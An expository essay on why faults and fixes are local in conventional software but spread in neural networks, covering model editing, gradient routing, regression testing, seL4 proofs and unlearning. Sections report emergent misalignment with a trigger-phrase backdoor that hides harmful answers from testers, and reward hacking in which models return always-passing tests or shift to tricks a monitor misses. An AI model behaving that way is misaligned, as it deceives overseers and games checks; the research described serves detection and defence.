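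An engineer can't tell from the size of a code change how much it will matter. In the usual text encoding, `>` is 00111110 and `<` is 00111100, so they differ by one bit. If that bit flips in the last line of the decimal function, the function wrongly ranks 9.13 above 9.25, but it also starts getting 9.11 and 9.9 right. Other small changes, such as a spelling mistake in a comment, have no effect.

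Parnas (1985), whose rule for dividing programs into modules came up earlier, wrote *Software Aspects of Strategic Defense Systems* just after resigning from a panel on the software for President Reagan's proposed missile defence. He explained that traditional engineers mostly work with continuous systems, in which small changes to the inputs always cause correspondingly small changes to the outputs. If they keep the parts of such a system within their normal range, they can rule out hidden surprises mathematically. Software has an enormous number of separate states, and continuous functions don't describe it. Parnas thought better technology would never remove this difference. He concluded that modules and mathematical logic help, but that people can't foresee all the ways in which the modules may interact.

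Trained networks behave more like the violin. Engineers often round a language model's weights from 16 bits each to eight or four so that it will run on cheaper hardware. Four bits can distinguish only 16 values, so nearly every weight changes, yet the model usually gets only slightly worse. (Rounding to still fewer bits can ruin it.) One reason is that many of the errors cancel. Suppose a neuron adds up 4,096 weighted inputs, and rounding shifts each of them by 0.001, up or down at random:

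```
all errors in the same direction     4,096 × 0.001     = 4.096
typical total for random errors      √4,096 × 0.001    = 0.064
```

No one could treat the text of a program this way. If an engineer replaced every character of the decimal function with the nearest of 16 permitted characters, Python would reject the result. But numbers inside a program can sometimes be rounded without harm. In the chess example, changing the weight for an exposed king from −45 to −44 raises the score of move A from 10 to 12, and the machine still chooses A.

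Partridge (1995), in *On the difficulty of really considering a radical novelty*, used neural networks to argue against Dijkstra. Partridge called them a second way of programming computers and concluded that much of what Dijkstra presented as true of all computing is true only of conventional programs. Partridge seems to have been right at least about sensitivity to small changes. Someone who knew only how conventional programs and neural networks respond to small damage would probably rather depend on a network.

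A network's calculations may be continuous, but that doesn't give it the reliability Parnas associated with continuous systems. Its outputs can still change steeply, and a language model has to choose one token over another. Text doesn't change by tiny amounts either. Sandoval got opposite answers about which of 9.8 and 9.11 is larger from the same weights by changing the layout of the question.

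A language model's tolerance of small changes also makes it harder to find the cause of a failure. Forcing a check in a program to succeed, as Goedecke does, is informative because the program's behaviour often changes in an obvious way. If an engineer slightly changes one weight of a language model and sees no difference, she learns very little, because changing most of the other weights would probably have made no visible difference either.

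### Listing the routes from cause to effect

Many software faults occupy several places, some arise from the order in which events happen, and a tiny fault can make a whole program fail. Locality in real software therefore needs a weaker definition, which is that engineers can usually list the routes by which a cause could have reached the effect they are investigating. Each route runs through statements that store values, use them or decide what happens next. Memory errors and timing add routes that the names in the code don't show, but engineers know these kinds of route and can look for them.

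The list can be long. *An empirical study of static program slice size* (2007) computed every slice of 43 programs and found that, even with the most precise method, the average slice contained just under a third of the program. A third of the largest program, which had 136,000 lines, would be about 45,000 lines. An engineer can shorten the list by ignoring statements that didn't run when the program failed, and then discard others as she reads what they do.

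An engineer can also list the routes through a neural network, since every connection is known. But in an ordinary transformer, nearly every weight has some route to nearly every answer, so the list would contain almost the whole network, except for a few things such as experts that the router didn't select. She couldn't shorten it by reading the weights, the way she can shorten a list of statements by reading the code.

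## Can a behaviour of a trained network be traced to one place and changed there?

An engineer who can't shorten the list of routes through a network can still correct a wrong answer by training the network on the right one. But training on one answer usually changes others too. The two-weight network from the first section shows which ones. Both weights started at 0.5, and one step of gradient descent on the input (1, 2) raised the first by 0.05 and the second by 0.1. The same step also affects inputs that played no part in the training:

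```
input      overlap with (1, 2)          before   after    change
(1, 2)     1 × 1 + 2 × 2     =  5        1.5      1.75    +0.25
(2, 1)     1 × 2 + 2 × 1     =  4        1.5      1.7     +0.20
(2, −1)    1 × 2 + 2 × (−1)  =  0        0.5      0.5      0
(1, −2)    1 × 1 + 2 × (−2)  = −3       −0.5     −0.65    −0.15
```

The overlap of two inputs is the sum of the products of their matching entries. Each change in the last column is 0.05 times the overlap, where 0.05 is the step size (0.1) times the first output's shortfall (0.5). A correction therefore changes the output for another input in proportion to that input's overlap with the training input, and not at all if the overlap is zero.

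For small steps, roughly the same rule holds in a network with many layers, but with slopes in place of inputs. Each question has a list of slopes, one for each weight, which describe how much the answer would change if that weight changed. (In the two-weight network, these slopes are the inputs.) If the lists for two questions overlap, training on one also moves the answer to the other.

Training would be of little use if correcting a model's answer to one question did not also change its answers to similar ones. A model that learned that 9.8 is larger than 9.11 and still compared 7.8 and 7.11 as before would only have memorised an answer. But which other answers change depends on how the network represents the questions, and it may represent decimals and version numbers in much the same way. Correcting it on decimals could then lead it to say, wrongly, that software version 9.8 comes after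 version 9.11.

In 2015, engineers at Google described the practical problem as "Changing Anything Changes Everything". They were thinking of products whose developers repeatedly retrain a model on many input signals. If one signal changes, or the developers add or remove one, the weights on all the others may change. The slogan slightly overstates the effect of a single correction, since the output for (2, −1) didn't change. But an engineer can't calculate the overlap with every question that users might ask a language model.

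### Suppressing dates and Bible verses

Transluce corrected Llama 3.1 8B's answer about the number 9.11 without retraining the model, by suppressing activations associated with dates and Bible verses. To make such activations easy to find, the lab had recorded which texts made each neuron most active and trained a second model to summarise those texts in English. In *Scaling Automatic Neuron Description*, Choi, Huang and colleagues (2024) released descriptions of every neuron in Llama 3.1 8B and reported that, on automated measures, they were about as good as a human expert's.

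The researchers looked up the neurons that were most active on the question about 9.11, especially on the word "bigger". According to the online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the strongest neurons' associations also included the attacks of 11 September 2001.

The demonstration located an influence on the answer. It is better evidence than a plausible description alone, because the researchers changed the activations and the answer changed. But it didn't explain how the model compares two decimals once dates and verses no longer interfere, why the question's layout matters as much as Sandoval found, or which weights make these neurons respond to a question about numbers.

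Suppressing the activations also wasn't yet a repair, because it changes the calculation only while the suppression lasts and leaves the weights as they were. If developers made it permanent, they would have to find out what else those neurons do. A model without them might do worse on questions about the calendar, and because of superposition, a neuron that responds to Bible verses may also respond to things its description doesn't mention. The engineer who corrected the decimal function also had to consider its other uses, but she could search the program for them.

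### Finding a fact and rewriting it

Other researchers have tried to change the weights directly. Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, began by looking for the place where a language model recalls a fact, such as that the Space Needle is in Seattle. Their method, causal tracing, runs the model three times on a sentence like "The Space Needle is in downtown":

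1. In the clean run, the model predicts "Seattle", and the researchers record all its activations.
2. In the corrupted run, they add random noise to the numbers that represent "Space Needle", and the model usually loses the answer.
3. In the restoration run, they add the same noise but put back the recorded activations at one layer and one token. Then they measure how much of the probability of "Seattle" returns.

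Repeating the third run for every layer and token shows which places matter. Meng and colleagues averaged the results over 1,000 facts in GPT-2 XL, a model with 1.5 billion weights. The noise lowered the probability of the right answer by 18.6 percentage points. Restoring the activations at a single place, layer 15 at the last token of the subject's name, brought back 8.7 of those points. Feed-forward layers contributed much more there than attention layers. Meng and colleagues proposed that feed-forward layers in the middle of the network retrieve facts about a subject when the network processes the last token of its name.

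They tested this by rewriting facts, using a method called ROME (Rank-One Model Editing). ROME treats one table of weights in a feed-forward layer as a store of keys and values. A key is the pattern of activations that represents a subject, and the table turns it into a value, a pattern that carries information about that subject. Moving the Space Needle to Paris takes three steps:

1. Find the key by running the model on 50 short random openings, each followed by "Space Needle", and averaging the activations.
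2. Search for a value that makes the model say "Paris" but hardly alters how it completes "Space Needle is a".
3. Change the table so that the key now produces the new value.

The two-weight network illustrates the third step. The key (1, 2) produces 1.5 and should produce 2. The change to the weights is the missing 0.5 times the key, divided by the key's overlap with itself, which is 5. Adding the resulting (0.1, 0.2) to the weights raises the output to 2. The overlap rule still applies, so the output for (2, 1) also rises, from 1.5 to 1.9. ROME adjusts the direction of the change to reduce its effect on the outputs for keys that are common in a sample of Wikipedia text, but this doesn't eliminate the side effects.

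On a test with 10,000 facts, models edited with ROME gave the new answer 99.8% of the time. Ordinary fine-tuning of a single layer reached 99.6%. A variant of fine-tuning that limited how much each weight could change reached 92.3%, but only 47.2% when the researchers rephrased the question. On a harder set of false statements, Meng and colleagues found that ROME's edits carried over to new wordings without spreading too much to other subjects, while the other methods achieved only one of the two.

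### Does an edit have to be made where the fact is?

*Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023) found that an edit's success was "essentially unrelated" to where causal tracing had located the fact. This held for several models, datasets and methods of editing and tracing. ROME's success had seemed to confirm the locations found by tracing, but ROME and its successor MEMIT, which edits many facts at once, worked well in early and middle layers even when tracing located the fact elsewhere.

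This can happen because every layer of a transformer adds its output to the same running total of activations. A layer that contributed little to the answer "Seattle" can still be edited to add enough of "Paris" to outweigh it. Similarly, a programmer could correct the *Singer 2024* results page by swapping the two singers' names just before the page appears, without knowing where the comparison went wrong. A successful edit is therefore weak evidence that the editor has found the cause.

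Meng and colleagues had guessed that any of the middle layers could store a given fact equally well. That would explain why edits work in many places, but it would also mean that a map of where the model happens to recall a fact is not much help in choosing where to change it.

Changing a fact in a network should also change whatever follows from it. If the Space Needle were in Paris, it would be in France, and visitors would pay in euros. *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models* (2023) introduced a set of tests for such consequences and found that the leading editing methods often failed to update related facts consistently. An edit may also change facts that should stay the same.

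The overlap rule can account for both failures, because logically connected facts may have different patterns inside the network, and unconnected facts may have similar ones. *Efficiently Quantifying and Mitigating Ripple Effects in Model Editing* (2024) argues along these lines that unwanted side effects come mainly from correlations in a model's internal representations. A tourist-information program, by contrast, could store the city of each building and the country of each city. Changing the Space Needle's city would then also change its country, and nothing else, because a programmer had arranged the data to match the logic.

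### Edits that avoid other facts

An editor can also exploit the overlap rule. Suppose an engineer wants the two-weight network to give 2 for (1, 2) without changing its output for (2, 1). She needs a change to the weights that has no overlap with (2, 1), and any multiple of (−1, 2) will do. Multiplying it by one sixth gives the right size:

```
                      ordinary edit     protected edit
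change to weights      (0.1, 0.2)       (−0.17, 0.33)

input      before         after             after
(1, 2)      1.5            2.0               2.0
(2, 1)      1.5            1.9               1.5
(2, −1)     0.5            0.5              −0.17
```

The protected edit doesn't affect (2, 1), but it changes the weights more than the ordinary edit does, and it disturbs (2, −1), which the ordinary edit didn't affect. The engineer couldn't protect both inputs and still make an edit, because only a zero change has zero overlap with both. A network with two weights can change in only two independent directions. Larger networks have far more directions, but they also have many more facts to protect.

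*AlphaEdit* (Fang, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) applies this idea to language models. It uses 100,000 facts from Wikipedia to estimate which keys to protect, then confines every edit to the directions that have no overlap with those keys (the null space). In practice the keys overlap at least slightly with nearly every direction, so the method treats any overlap below a chosen threshold as zero.

Fang and colleagues made 2,000 edits to Llama 3 8B, each replacing a true statement with a false one. They then checked whether the model preferred the new statement to the old one, and how it did on closely related facts that should have stayed the same:

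| Method | Prefers the new statement | Score on related facts |
|---|---|---|
| Before editing | 7.9% | 89.5% |
| ROME | 64.4% | 49.4% |
| MEMIT | 65.7% | 51.6% |
| AlphaEdit | 98.9% | 67.9% |

AlphaEdit did much better than the older methods, but the score on related facts still fell by more than 20 points. The mathematical guarantee covers the sampled keys, up to the threshold. The test deliberately uses subjects that resemble the edited ones, so their keys probably overlap with the edits more than most keys do.

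Suresh and Hariharan (2026) repeated the experiment in *Reproducibility Study of "AlphaEdit"* and obtained nearly the same scores after 2,000 edits, then continued to 10,000. Performance was stable up to about 3,000 edits, but by 5,000 all four models they tested preferred the new statement only 48–49% of the time, about what guessing would give. Llama 3 8B's score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, fell from about 0.6 to nearly 0.1 by the end. The edits may have used up the directions that were free at the start, as in the two-weight example. But one older model, GPT-J, recovered almost fully by 10,000 edits, and Suresh and Hariharan couldn't explain why.

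How well the method works also depends on how the network is built. It worked well on Qwen2.5, but it hardly changed Phi-3's preferences, and Gemma-2 favoured the new statement less than half the time. Suresh and Hariharan suspect that Gemma-2 breaks an assumption in the method's mathematics, because it rescales the output of each feed-forward layer after the edited table. They also found that edited models often wrote incoherent text even when they scored well on the edited facts, so the high scores may overstate how usable the models were. They couldn't tell whether the editing or the published code caused the incoherence.

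The models in this study all have eight billion weights or fewer, and most are several years old. Still, the study suggests that developers can correct separate facts by editing weights, but only a limited number of them.

### Insecure code and unrelated questions

Fine-tuning on one narrow task has produced a more serious kind of spread. In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which a user asks for help with code and the assistant supplies code with an undisclosed security hole. None of the examples discussed ethics or politics. They then asked the model open-ended questions unrelated to programming. Its answers included dangerous advice and claims that AIs should enslave humans. On eight selected questions, about 20% of its answers were harmful in this way, whereas the original GPT-4o gave no such answers.

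Because the questions were selected, 20% isn't an estimate of how the model would behave in ordinary use. But the result is hard to dismiss, because fine-tuning comparison models on secure code didn't have this effect, and neither did fine-tuning them on the same insecure code when the user had asked for it for a computer security class. The code alone therefore can't have caused the effect, which also depended on the situation in which the assistant supplied it.

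In another version, the examples contained insecure code only when the user's message included a certain trigger phrase. The resulting model gave harmful answers to unrelated questions when the phrase was present but hardly ever did otherwise, so a developer who tested it without the phrase would probably have missed the problem.

A programmer who put a security hole in a file-handling module wouldn't expect the program's advice about relationships to change as well. Training a network to write insecure code can change its relationship advice if the gradients that make insecure code more likely overlap with those that make other harmful answers more likely. This explanation doesn't predict that they will overlap, and the size of the effect surprised researchers.

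In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Wang and colleagues at OpenAI looked for the cause in the model's activations. They used a sparse autoencoder to identify features and found several that were more active after the fine-tuning than before. The one with the strongest effect, which they called a "toxic persona" feature, was normally active on text such as quotations from morally questionable characters. Adding this feature to the original model's activations made that model give harmful answers, and subtracting it from the fine-tuned model's activations made harmful answers less frequent. Further fine-tuning on a few hundred harmless examples restored the earlier behaviour.

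A change that shows up in answers on many subjects can therefore have a fairly compact internal cause. Similarly, if a hundred functions in a program read one global variable and its value is wrong, the program can fail in ways that look unrelated until an engineer finds the variable.

However, the feature is a direction in the activations, and the altered weights that raise it may lie in many tables. Wang and colleagues found a place to measure and control the behaviour, but they did not find a small set of weights that stores it. They could also compare the model with its version from before the fine-tuning, much as an engineer using bisection has an earlier version of the program that worked. Developers may have no such version if an unwanted behaviour arose early in a model's original training.

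### Training a capability into a chosen place

Gradient routing lets engineers choose before training where a network will learn something, whereas the methods above are used to search for it afterwards. In *Gradient Routing*, Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024) label some of the training data and let the labelled examples change only a chosen part of the network. In the two-weight network, an engineer could make the example (1, 2) change only the second weight by multiplying the slope of the first weight by zero. The first weight would stay at 0.5 and the second would move to 0.6, though both would still contribute to the output.

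Cloud and colleagues first tried this on a network that compresses pictures of handwritten digits into 32 numbers and then redraws them. They routed the digits 0–4 to the first 16 numbers and 5–9 to the last 16. To check the separation, they trained another network to redraw every digit from the last 16 numbers alone. It could redraw 5–9, but it produced nearly the same image for every digit from 0 to 4. This separation doesn't happen by itself, since an ordinary network trained on only one set of digits can redraw the other set fairly well.

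Cloud and colleagues also trained a language model with 303 million weights and routed just one token, "California", to a single entry in the list of numbers that passes between layers. Afterwards, the tokens most closely aligned with that entry included not only "California" but also "Oregon", "Texas" and "Sacramento". They use "absorption" to describe this tendency of a specialised part of a network to pick up related material that nobody labelled. The overlap rule gives a reason to expect it, since training on "Sacramento" should have large slopes where the network already handles "California".

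Absorption matters because developers who try to keep dangerous knowledge out of a model by filtering its training data will miss some of the relevant texts. In *Beyond Data Filtering*, Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) tested a refined version of gradient routing on a small model trained on stories in English and Spanish. They tried to confine the Spanish to a removable part of the network, but left 20% of the Spanish text (144 million tokens) unlabelled. After they removed that part, the model was about as good at Spanish as an ordinary model trained on 965,000 Spanish tokens, or 0.7% of the unlabelled text. Less Spanish leaked into the rest of the network in larger models, though the largest tested had only 64 million weights.

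Shilov and colleagues then trained a model with 254 million weights on English Wikipedia and tried to confine its knowledge of biology to one attention head out of 32 and 64 neurons out of 4,096 in each layer. After they removed those parts, the model had less knowledge of biology than models trained on filtered data with the same level of general knowledge. However, its general knowledge only matched that of an ordinary model trained with about 5% less computation.

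### Separate modules for separate users

Developers may want to keep a capability for some users and remove it for others. In *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026) add small modules to each feed-forward layer, one for each subject they might want to remove. Training on virology updates the virology module, which developers can later switch off.

To measure the separation, Roland and colleagues calculate what fraction of an ordinary model's training would produce the same loss, as Bushnaq and colleagues did for their pieces of weights. A score of 1 would match the ordinary model. In a test on children's stories, topics whose module was on scored 0.95 on average, compared with 0.96 for models trained separately on filtered data. One topic whose module was off scored 0.61, compared with 0.65 for the filtered models. Neither score is near zero because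 a model can learn much of what it needs for one kind of story from other kinds. General performance was 0.94, slightly below the filtered models' 0.96.

The same approach separated virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp in a model with 800 million weights. Its results were close to filtering's, and it needed one training run instead of five. The modules added at most 10% to the active weights in the feed-forward layers. When Roland and colleagues labelled only half of the data, the score on the removed subjects was 0.60, compared with 0.85 for filtering.

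These are good results for a method that changes only where a network learns. They held at sizes up to five billion weights, with a single run at each of the two largest sizes. But the modules don't contain everything the network learned about their subjects. In the experiment with 800 million weights, half of the training batches on these subjects also updated the shared weights, because the model learns the subjects less well when they are completely isolated. Roland and colleagues acknowledge that a clean separation may be impossible when a harmful capability overlaps substantially with a useful one. They also don't know whether the separation would survive the further training that turns a language model into a chatbot.

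### Cheating that a monitor misses

In *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL*, Ward, Hu and colleagues (2026) applied gradient routing to a behaviour instead of a subject. They worked with reinforcement learning, in which a program scores a model's attempts at a task and training makes high-scoring attempts more likely. Models often find ways to score well without doing what the developers wanted, which researchers call reward hacking.

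In Ward and colleagues' main experiment, the model had to combine some numbers into an arithmetic expression with a given value. It also had to return the code that tested its answer, and it earned full marks if the answer passed. The model could cheat by returning a test that accepts anything, deleting the rule against using a number twice, or substituting an easier problem. They set up a monitor that could detect only the first trick.

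Penalising the model whenever the monitor flagged an attempt stopped the first trick, but the model learned the second instead. Ward and colleagues therefore left the scores alone and used the monitor only to decide which weights to train. They added two sets of neurons to an existing model with eight billion weights. Flagged attempts updated one set, and unflagged attempts updated both. After training, they removed the set that had learned from the flagged attempts:

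| Training method | Cheating afterwards |
|---|---|
| Penalty for flagged attempts | about 26% |
| Two sets of neurons without routing, one removed | about 22% |
| Routing, before removal | up to 38% |
| Routing, after removal | nearly zero |

The comparison without routing shows that just removing some new neurons isn't enough. After the removal, the routed model solved about 16 percentage points more problems than the starting model on a version of the task where cheating was impossible, so the useful learning had mostly gone into the remaining neurons. The tricks that the monitor couldn't detect also didn't become more common.

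The method needed extra training on a second task that offered no chance to cheat, with only the permanent neurons switched on. It also needed a monitor that could recognise at least some of the cheating. In a variant where only half the problems allowed cheating, the method did no better than one simpler method, which adds an instruction to the model's prompt during training and removes it afterwards.

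### Is the spread a property of weights?

Boiten complained that developers can't confine retraining to the fault they want to correct. This is largely true of ordinary fine-tuning, but some networks can be changed more selectively. Tracr compiles programs into network weights, so a programmer who changes one step of a program knows which weights will change and why. Gradient routing separates functions less cleanly, but it works in networks that learn from examples. Its only change to ordinary gradient descent is to control which weights each example can update, so much of the non-locality in current models must come from training methods that don't control this.

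Ordinary training can produce locality by accident. *Can Capability Enhancement be Localized?* (2026) proves a theorem about a toy model in which three attention heads can each contribute to three features. If the starting weights are small enough, plain gradient descent puts nearly all of each feature into one head. The contributions of the other two heads stay about as small as the fourth power of the starting weights. A head's contribution is roughly a product of four weights, so it grows slowly while all four are small. The head with the most favourable starting weights corrects the error before the others have grown. Which head this is depends on the random starting weights, and each head is equally likely.

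The features in this toy model don't interfere with each other, which makes locality much easier than in a language model. The theorem shows that each feature has a definite place, but nobody chose that place, as a programmer usually would in written software, and an engineer would have to look for it again in every newly trained copy.

Some of the spread would remain under any training method that lets a network generalise. If no two questions shared weights, a correction would never cause side effects, but the network would amount to a table of memorised answers. Programs share code for much the same reason. Correcting the decimal function changes the result everywhere the program calls it, as its programmers intend. But the engineer can search for those calls before she makes the change, while someone who fine-tunes a language model usually finds out what else used the altered weights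 by testing the model afterwards.

Developers could reduce this difference by routing more of what a model learns, though this would take some extra computation and somewhat reduce general performance. They would also have to name each subject or behaviour before training and recognise at least some examples of it. They might do this for virology or for cheating on tests, but before 2024 hardly anyone would have thought of reserving part of a model for comparing decimals with different numbers of digits.

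## How can one tell that a fix worked and broke nothing else?

The engineer who rewrote the decimal function can run it on "13.11" and "13.8" and see that it now puts Sun Nan first. This shows that the fix works on the case that prompted it, but she needs other evidence to tell whether it broke anything else.

Suppose a colleague had used the same function to check for software updates. Version 3.11 comes after version 3.9, so the old function gave the right answer there. The new one compares decimal values and returns 3.9. A search for the function's name lists the lines that call it:

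```
results.py    winner  = larger(share_a, share_b)
tickets.py    highest = larger(price, highest)
updates.py    newest  = larger(installed, available)
```

The names on the last line suggest that her change could break the update check. She can keep the old code under a new name, `later_version`, and make the update check call it instead. Her search won't find programs at other companies that use the function, so it works best when she controls all the code that could depend on the function.

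### Reading, testing and coverage

Programmers also check a change by reading the difference between the old and new versions. A tool prints it with a minus sign before each deleted line and a plus sign before each added one:

```
+from decimal import Decimal
-    a_whole, a_rest = a.split(".")
-    b_whole, b_rest = b.split(".")
-    if int(a_whole) != int(b_whole):
-        return a if int(a_whole) > int(b_whole) else b
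-    return a if int(a_rest) > int(b_rest) else b
+    return a if Decimal(a) > Decimal(b) else b
```

Everything the tool doesn't list is unchanged. A reviewer can also work out effects that nobody asked for. The new function accepts "9", which caused an error in the old one. It also treats 9.10 and 9.1 as equal and returns whichever came second, whereas the old one always returned 9.10.

Regression tests catch some of what reviewers miss. Programmers run the same tests after every change, so a test that used to pass and now fails points to something the change broke:

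| Test | Old function | New function |
|---|---|---|
| The larger of 9.25 and 9.13 is 9.25 | passes | passes |
| The larger of 9.11 and 9.9 is 9.9 | fails | passes |
| The update check prefers 3.11 to 3.9 | passes | fails |

The last test helps only if somebody wrote it before the change. Bun's translation into Rust passed the program's existing tests but still had 19 known regressions.

Coverage is the share of a program's lines or branches that the tests run. It is more useful for finding gaps in the tests than for judging whether the code is right. The old decimal function is faulty, yet it passes four tests that together follow all four of its paths (8.5 against 9.5 and 9.25 against 9.13, each in both orders). But if no test runs a line, the engineer knows she has no test evidence about that line.

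Even with all these checks, programmers often get fixes wrong. *How Do Fixes Become Bugs?* (Yin, Yuan and colleagues, 2011) examined post-release fixes to Linux, OpenSolaris, FreeBSD and a commercial operating system. Depending on the system, at least 14.8% to 24.4% of the sampled fixes were incorrect and affected users. For concurrency bugs, the share was 39%. Developers who had never touched the files in question made 27% of the incorrect fixes, which fits Naur's view that a programmer needs to know a program well to change it safely. A fix for one regression can also cause another. Xiao, Zheng and colleagues studied sequences of such fixes in *An Empirical Study of Regression Bug Chains in Linux*.

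These figures come from some of the hardest code to change, and they include only mistakes that somebody later noticed. They show that software fixes are not reliably correct. But when a fix fails, the engineer has a good chance of finding out why, because they can read the faulty fix as easily as the original fault.

### Proving that a program is correct

A proof can cover inputs that nobody has tried. For the new decimal function, the statement to prove is that it returns one of its two inputs and that the other input isn't larger. There are only two cases:

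```
Decimal(a) > Decimal(b)     it returns a, and b is not larger
otherwise                   it returns b, and a is not larger
```

This proves the statement for infinitely many pairs, provided both inputs are valid decimals and Python's `Decimal` works correctly. An attempt to prove the same statement about the old function fails at the last line, because 11 being larger than 9 doesn't make 9.11 larger than 9.9. Attempting the proof would therefore have exposed a fault that tests with full coverage missed. It wouldn't have protected the update check, because the statement is only about decimals.

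The best-known large example is seL4, a microkernel, which is the small central part of an operating system that controls what every other program may do with the computer's memory and processor. According to Trustworthy Systems, the research group that created it, seL4 had 8,700 lines of C and 600 lines of assembly code (instructions written almost directly for the processor) when the team completed the proof in 2009. The proof covered 7,500 lines of the C and left out the assembly code and the 1,200 lines of C that start the system. People wrote the proof, which was 200,000 lines long, and a computer checked every step. Design, programming and verification together took about 25 person-years. Heiser (2026), in *seL4*, puts the original correctness proof at 11 person-years, not counting tools that other projects could reuse.

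The proof establishes that the C code does only what the specification allows, whatever calls other programs make to it. Other people using the kernel had found 16 defects in it before the team began verifying the C code in earnest. Verification found another 144, many of them typing mistakes or misreadings of the design.

After a change, the team runs the proof again, and the computer rejects any step that no longer holds. The proof therefore serves as a regression test for every possible input, though repairing it can take a lot of work. In one case, the developers added a faster way for programs to reply to messages. They changed less than 5% of the code, but the new feature violated assumptions that much of the proof depended on, and re-verifying the kernel took about a person-year.

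Every proof also has assumptions. The first version of this one assumed that the compiler was correct, but the team later removed that assumption by proving that the binary does the same as the C code. According to Heiser, the proofs still rely on the hardware, the start-up code and the small amount of assembly code being correct. They apply only when the kernel runs on a single processor core, and they don't rule out information leaks through timing. The specification could also be wrong, though the team reduced that risk by proving that it protects the confidentiality, integrity and availability of the programs running on top.

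Recent releases suggest that the proofs have been useful. In November 2025, the seL4 Foundation's *seL4 Version 14.0.0 Release* announced a fix for a crash that had been possible since version 4.0.0, but only in unverified configurations. By July 2026, according to the *seL4 Version 16.0.0 Release*, the developers had proved that a configuration for systems that mix critical and less critical tasks was correct on one type of processor. Work on these proofs uncovered some of the bugs fixed in that release. In *seL4 News*, the foundation reports an audit of code outside the proofs for version 17.0.0 and thanks Anthropic for finding some of the problems.

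Few programs have anything like this. Heiser estimates that verification effort grows with the square of the specification's size. At that rate, a specification ten times as large as seL4's would take 100 times the effort, or 1,100 person-years. If programmers could divide it into ten independent parts, each the size of seL4's specification, the total would fall to 110 person-years. Modules reduce testing effort in the same way, but both reductions depend on the parts being independent, which they seldom are. In the *seL4 Summit 2026 Abstracts*, Anjana Rajan warns that every component may behave exactly as proven while the whole system remains unpredictable.

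### Is regression testing possible for a network?

Developers of neural networks keep fixed sets of questions, called benchmarks or evaluations, and rerun them after each change. If a model used to rank 9.25 above 9.13 and no longer does, they can detect this the same way a software engineer would. Boiten's claim that regression testing is impossible for networks is therefore wrong if taken literally.

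Boiten's argument is stronger for the rest of the evidence. An engineer can subtract the old weights from the new ones and get an exact list of what changed. For the two-weight network, that list is enough to predict every effect of a training step without running a test. For Llama 3.1 8B, the list would have up to eight billion entries, and the effect of each would depend on activations that differ from one question to the next, so the list wouldn't help her decide which questions to ask.

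Test coverage is even harder to carry over from written software to neural networks. It is ordinarily measured as the share of the code's lines that the tests run, but a single question runs nearly every line of the code that operates a network, so one test would be enough. In *DeepXplore* (2017), Pei, Cao and colleagues proposed instead counting the neurons that at least one test activates above some threshold. But Harel-Canada, Wang and colleagues, in *Is Neuron Coverage a Meaningful Measure for Testing Deep Neural Networks?* (2020), found that generating tests to raise this number tended to produce less natural inputs and reveal fewer defects. One neuron can contribute to many behaviours, so a test that activates it for one behaviour is weak evidence about the rest.

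Developers of language models try to cover a range of subjects, with questions on law, arithmetic, programming and so on. That is sensible, but they choose the subjects based on what people think might go wrong. A benchmark could include thousands of arithmetic problems and no pair of decimals with different numbers of digits. Its makers would have no equivalent of an unexecuted line of code to show them what they had left out.

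### The questions a better model gets wrong

An average score can also hide regressions in the questions that developers do ask. Yan, Xiong and colleagues (2020), in *Positive-Congruent Training*, call an input a negative flip if the old model got it right and the new one gets it wrong. Suppose that developers test two versions of a model on 1,000 questions:

| | New model right | New model wrong | Total |
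|---|---|---|---|
| Old model right | 870 | 30 | 900 |
| Old model wrong | 50 | 50 | 100 |
| Total | 920 | 80 | 1,000 |

Accuracy rises from 90% to 92%, but 3% of the 1,000 questions are negative flips, which the old model answered correctly and the new model gets wrong. These account for 30 of the new model's 80 errors, and the update would break a product that relied on those 30 answers. If the two models' errors had been unrelated, there would have been about 72 negative flips (8% of the 900 questions the old model answered correctly), so the models in this example share many of their weaknesses.

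Sheng and Lu (2026), in *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*, looked for negative flips in five real updates of language models with seven to nine billion weights. Each update raised average accuracy by 4 to 20 percentage points. The old models had solved 43 to 125 problems in a small programming set, and each update broke 10 to 17 of those solutions, or at least 8% in every case. In the update from Qwen2.5 to Qwen3, the answer to a question about the loudest animal on Earth changed from the blue whale, which the benchmark counts as correct, to the howler monkey.

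These were new versions of whole models, so a small correction might cause fewer flips. Sheng and Lu also took one answer per question from each model, using a setting that makes the output repeatable. Some flips may be borderline cases that another wording would reverse, but users usually see only one answer too.

Sheng and Lu then tried to predict which answers had got worse. On multiple-choice questions, the new model's low confidence was the best warning. On programming problems, the difference between the two versions' predictions was often a better one. No signal worked best in every case. In three trials they sent the riskiest 10% of questions back to the old model, but only one trial produced a clear overall gain, because the old model also got some questions wrong that the new one had answered correctly.

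Developers can also train against negative flips. Yan and colleagues trained the new model to imitate the old one, with extra weight on the examples the old one had classified correctly. *Multimodal Abstention That Preserves Acquired Correct Answers* (2026) describes other methods, which set a limit on the rate of negative flips, sometimes zero, and improve the model within it. A programming team normally expects every old regression test to pass. These developers often have to decide how many failures to accept, and their limit applies only to the examples they measure.

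### Knowledge that seems to be gone

Some fixes are meant to remove knowledge, such as knowledge that would help someone make a biological weapon. Training a model to lose such knowledge is called unlearning. One can test it by asking the model about the subject, but a wrong answer could mean either that the knowledge is gone or that the model still has it and no longer gives it.

Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, devised a test of whether unlearning removes facts or only hides them. They divided the facts to be removed into groups, chosen so that knowing one group doesn't help anyone guess another, much as knowing some people's birthdays doesn't reveal other people's. After unlearning, they fine-tuned the model on some of the facts and asked about the rest. This training couldn't have brought back the rest if unlearning had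 removed them. Yet for facts the models had learned in their original training, it recovered 88% of the accuracy from before unlearning.

Even rounding can undo the removal. Zhang, Wang and colleagues, in *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization* (2024), studied unlearning methods that try to preserve a model's other abilities. The treated models kept 21% of the unwanted knowledge on average, but 83% once the researchers had rounded the weights to four bits. Such methods change each weight only slightly, and rounding can erase the change:

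```
                     exact     rounded to the nearest 0.05
before unlearning    0.312     0.30
after unlearning     0.308     0.30
```

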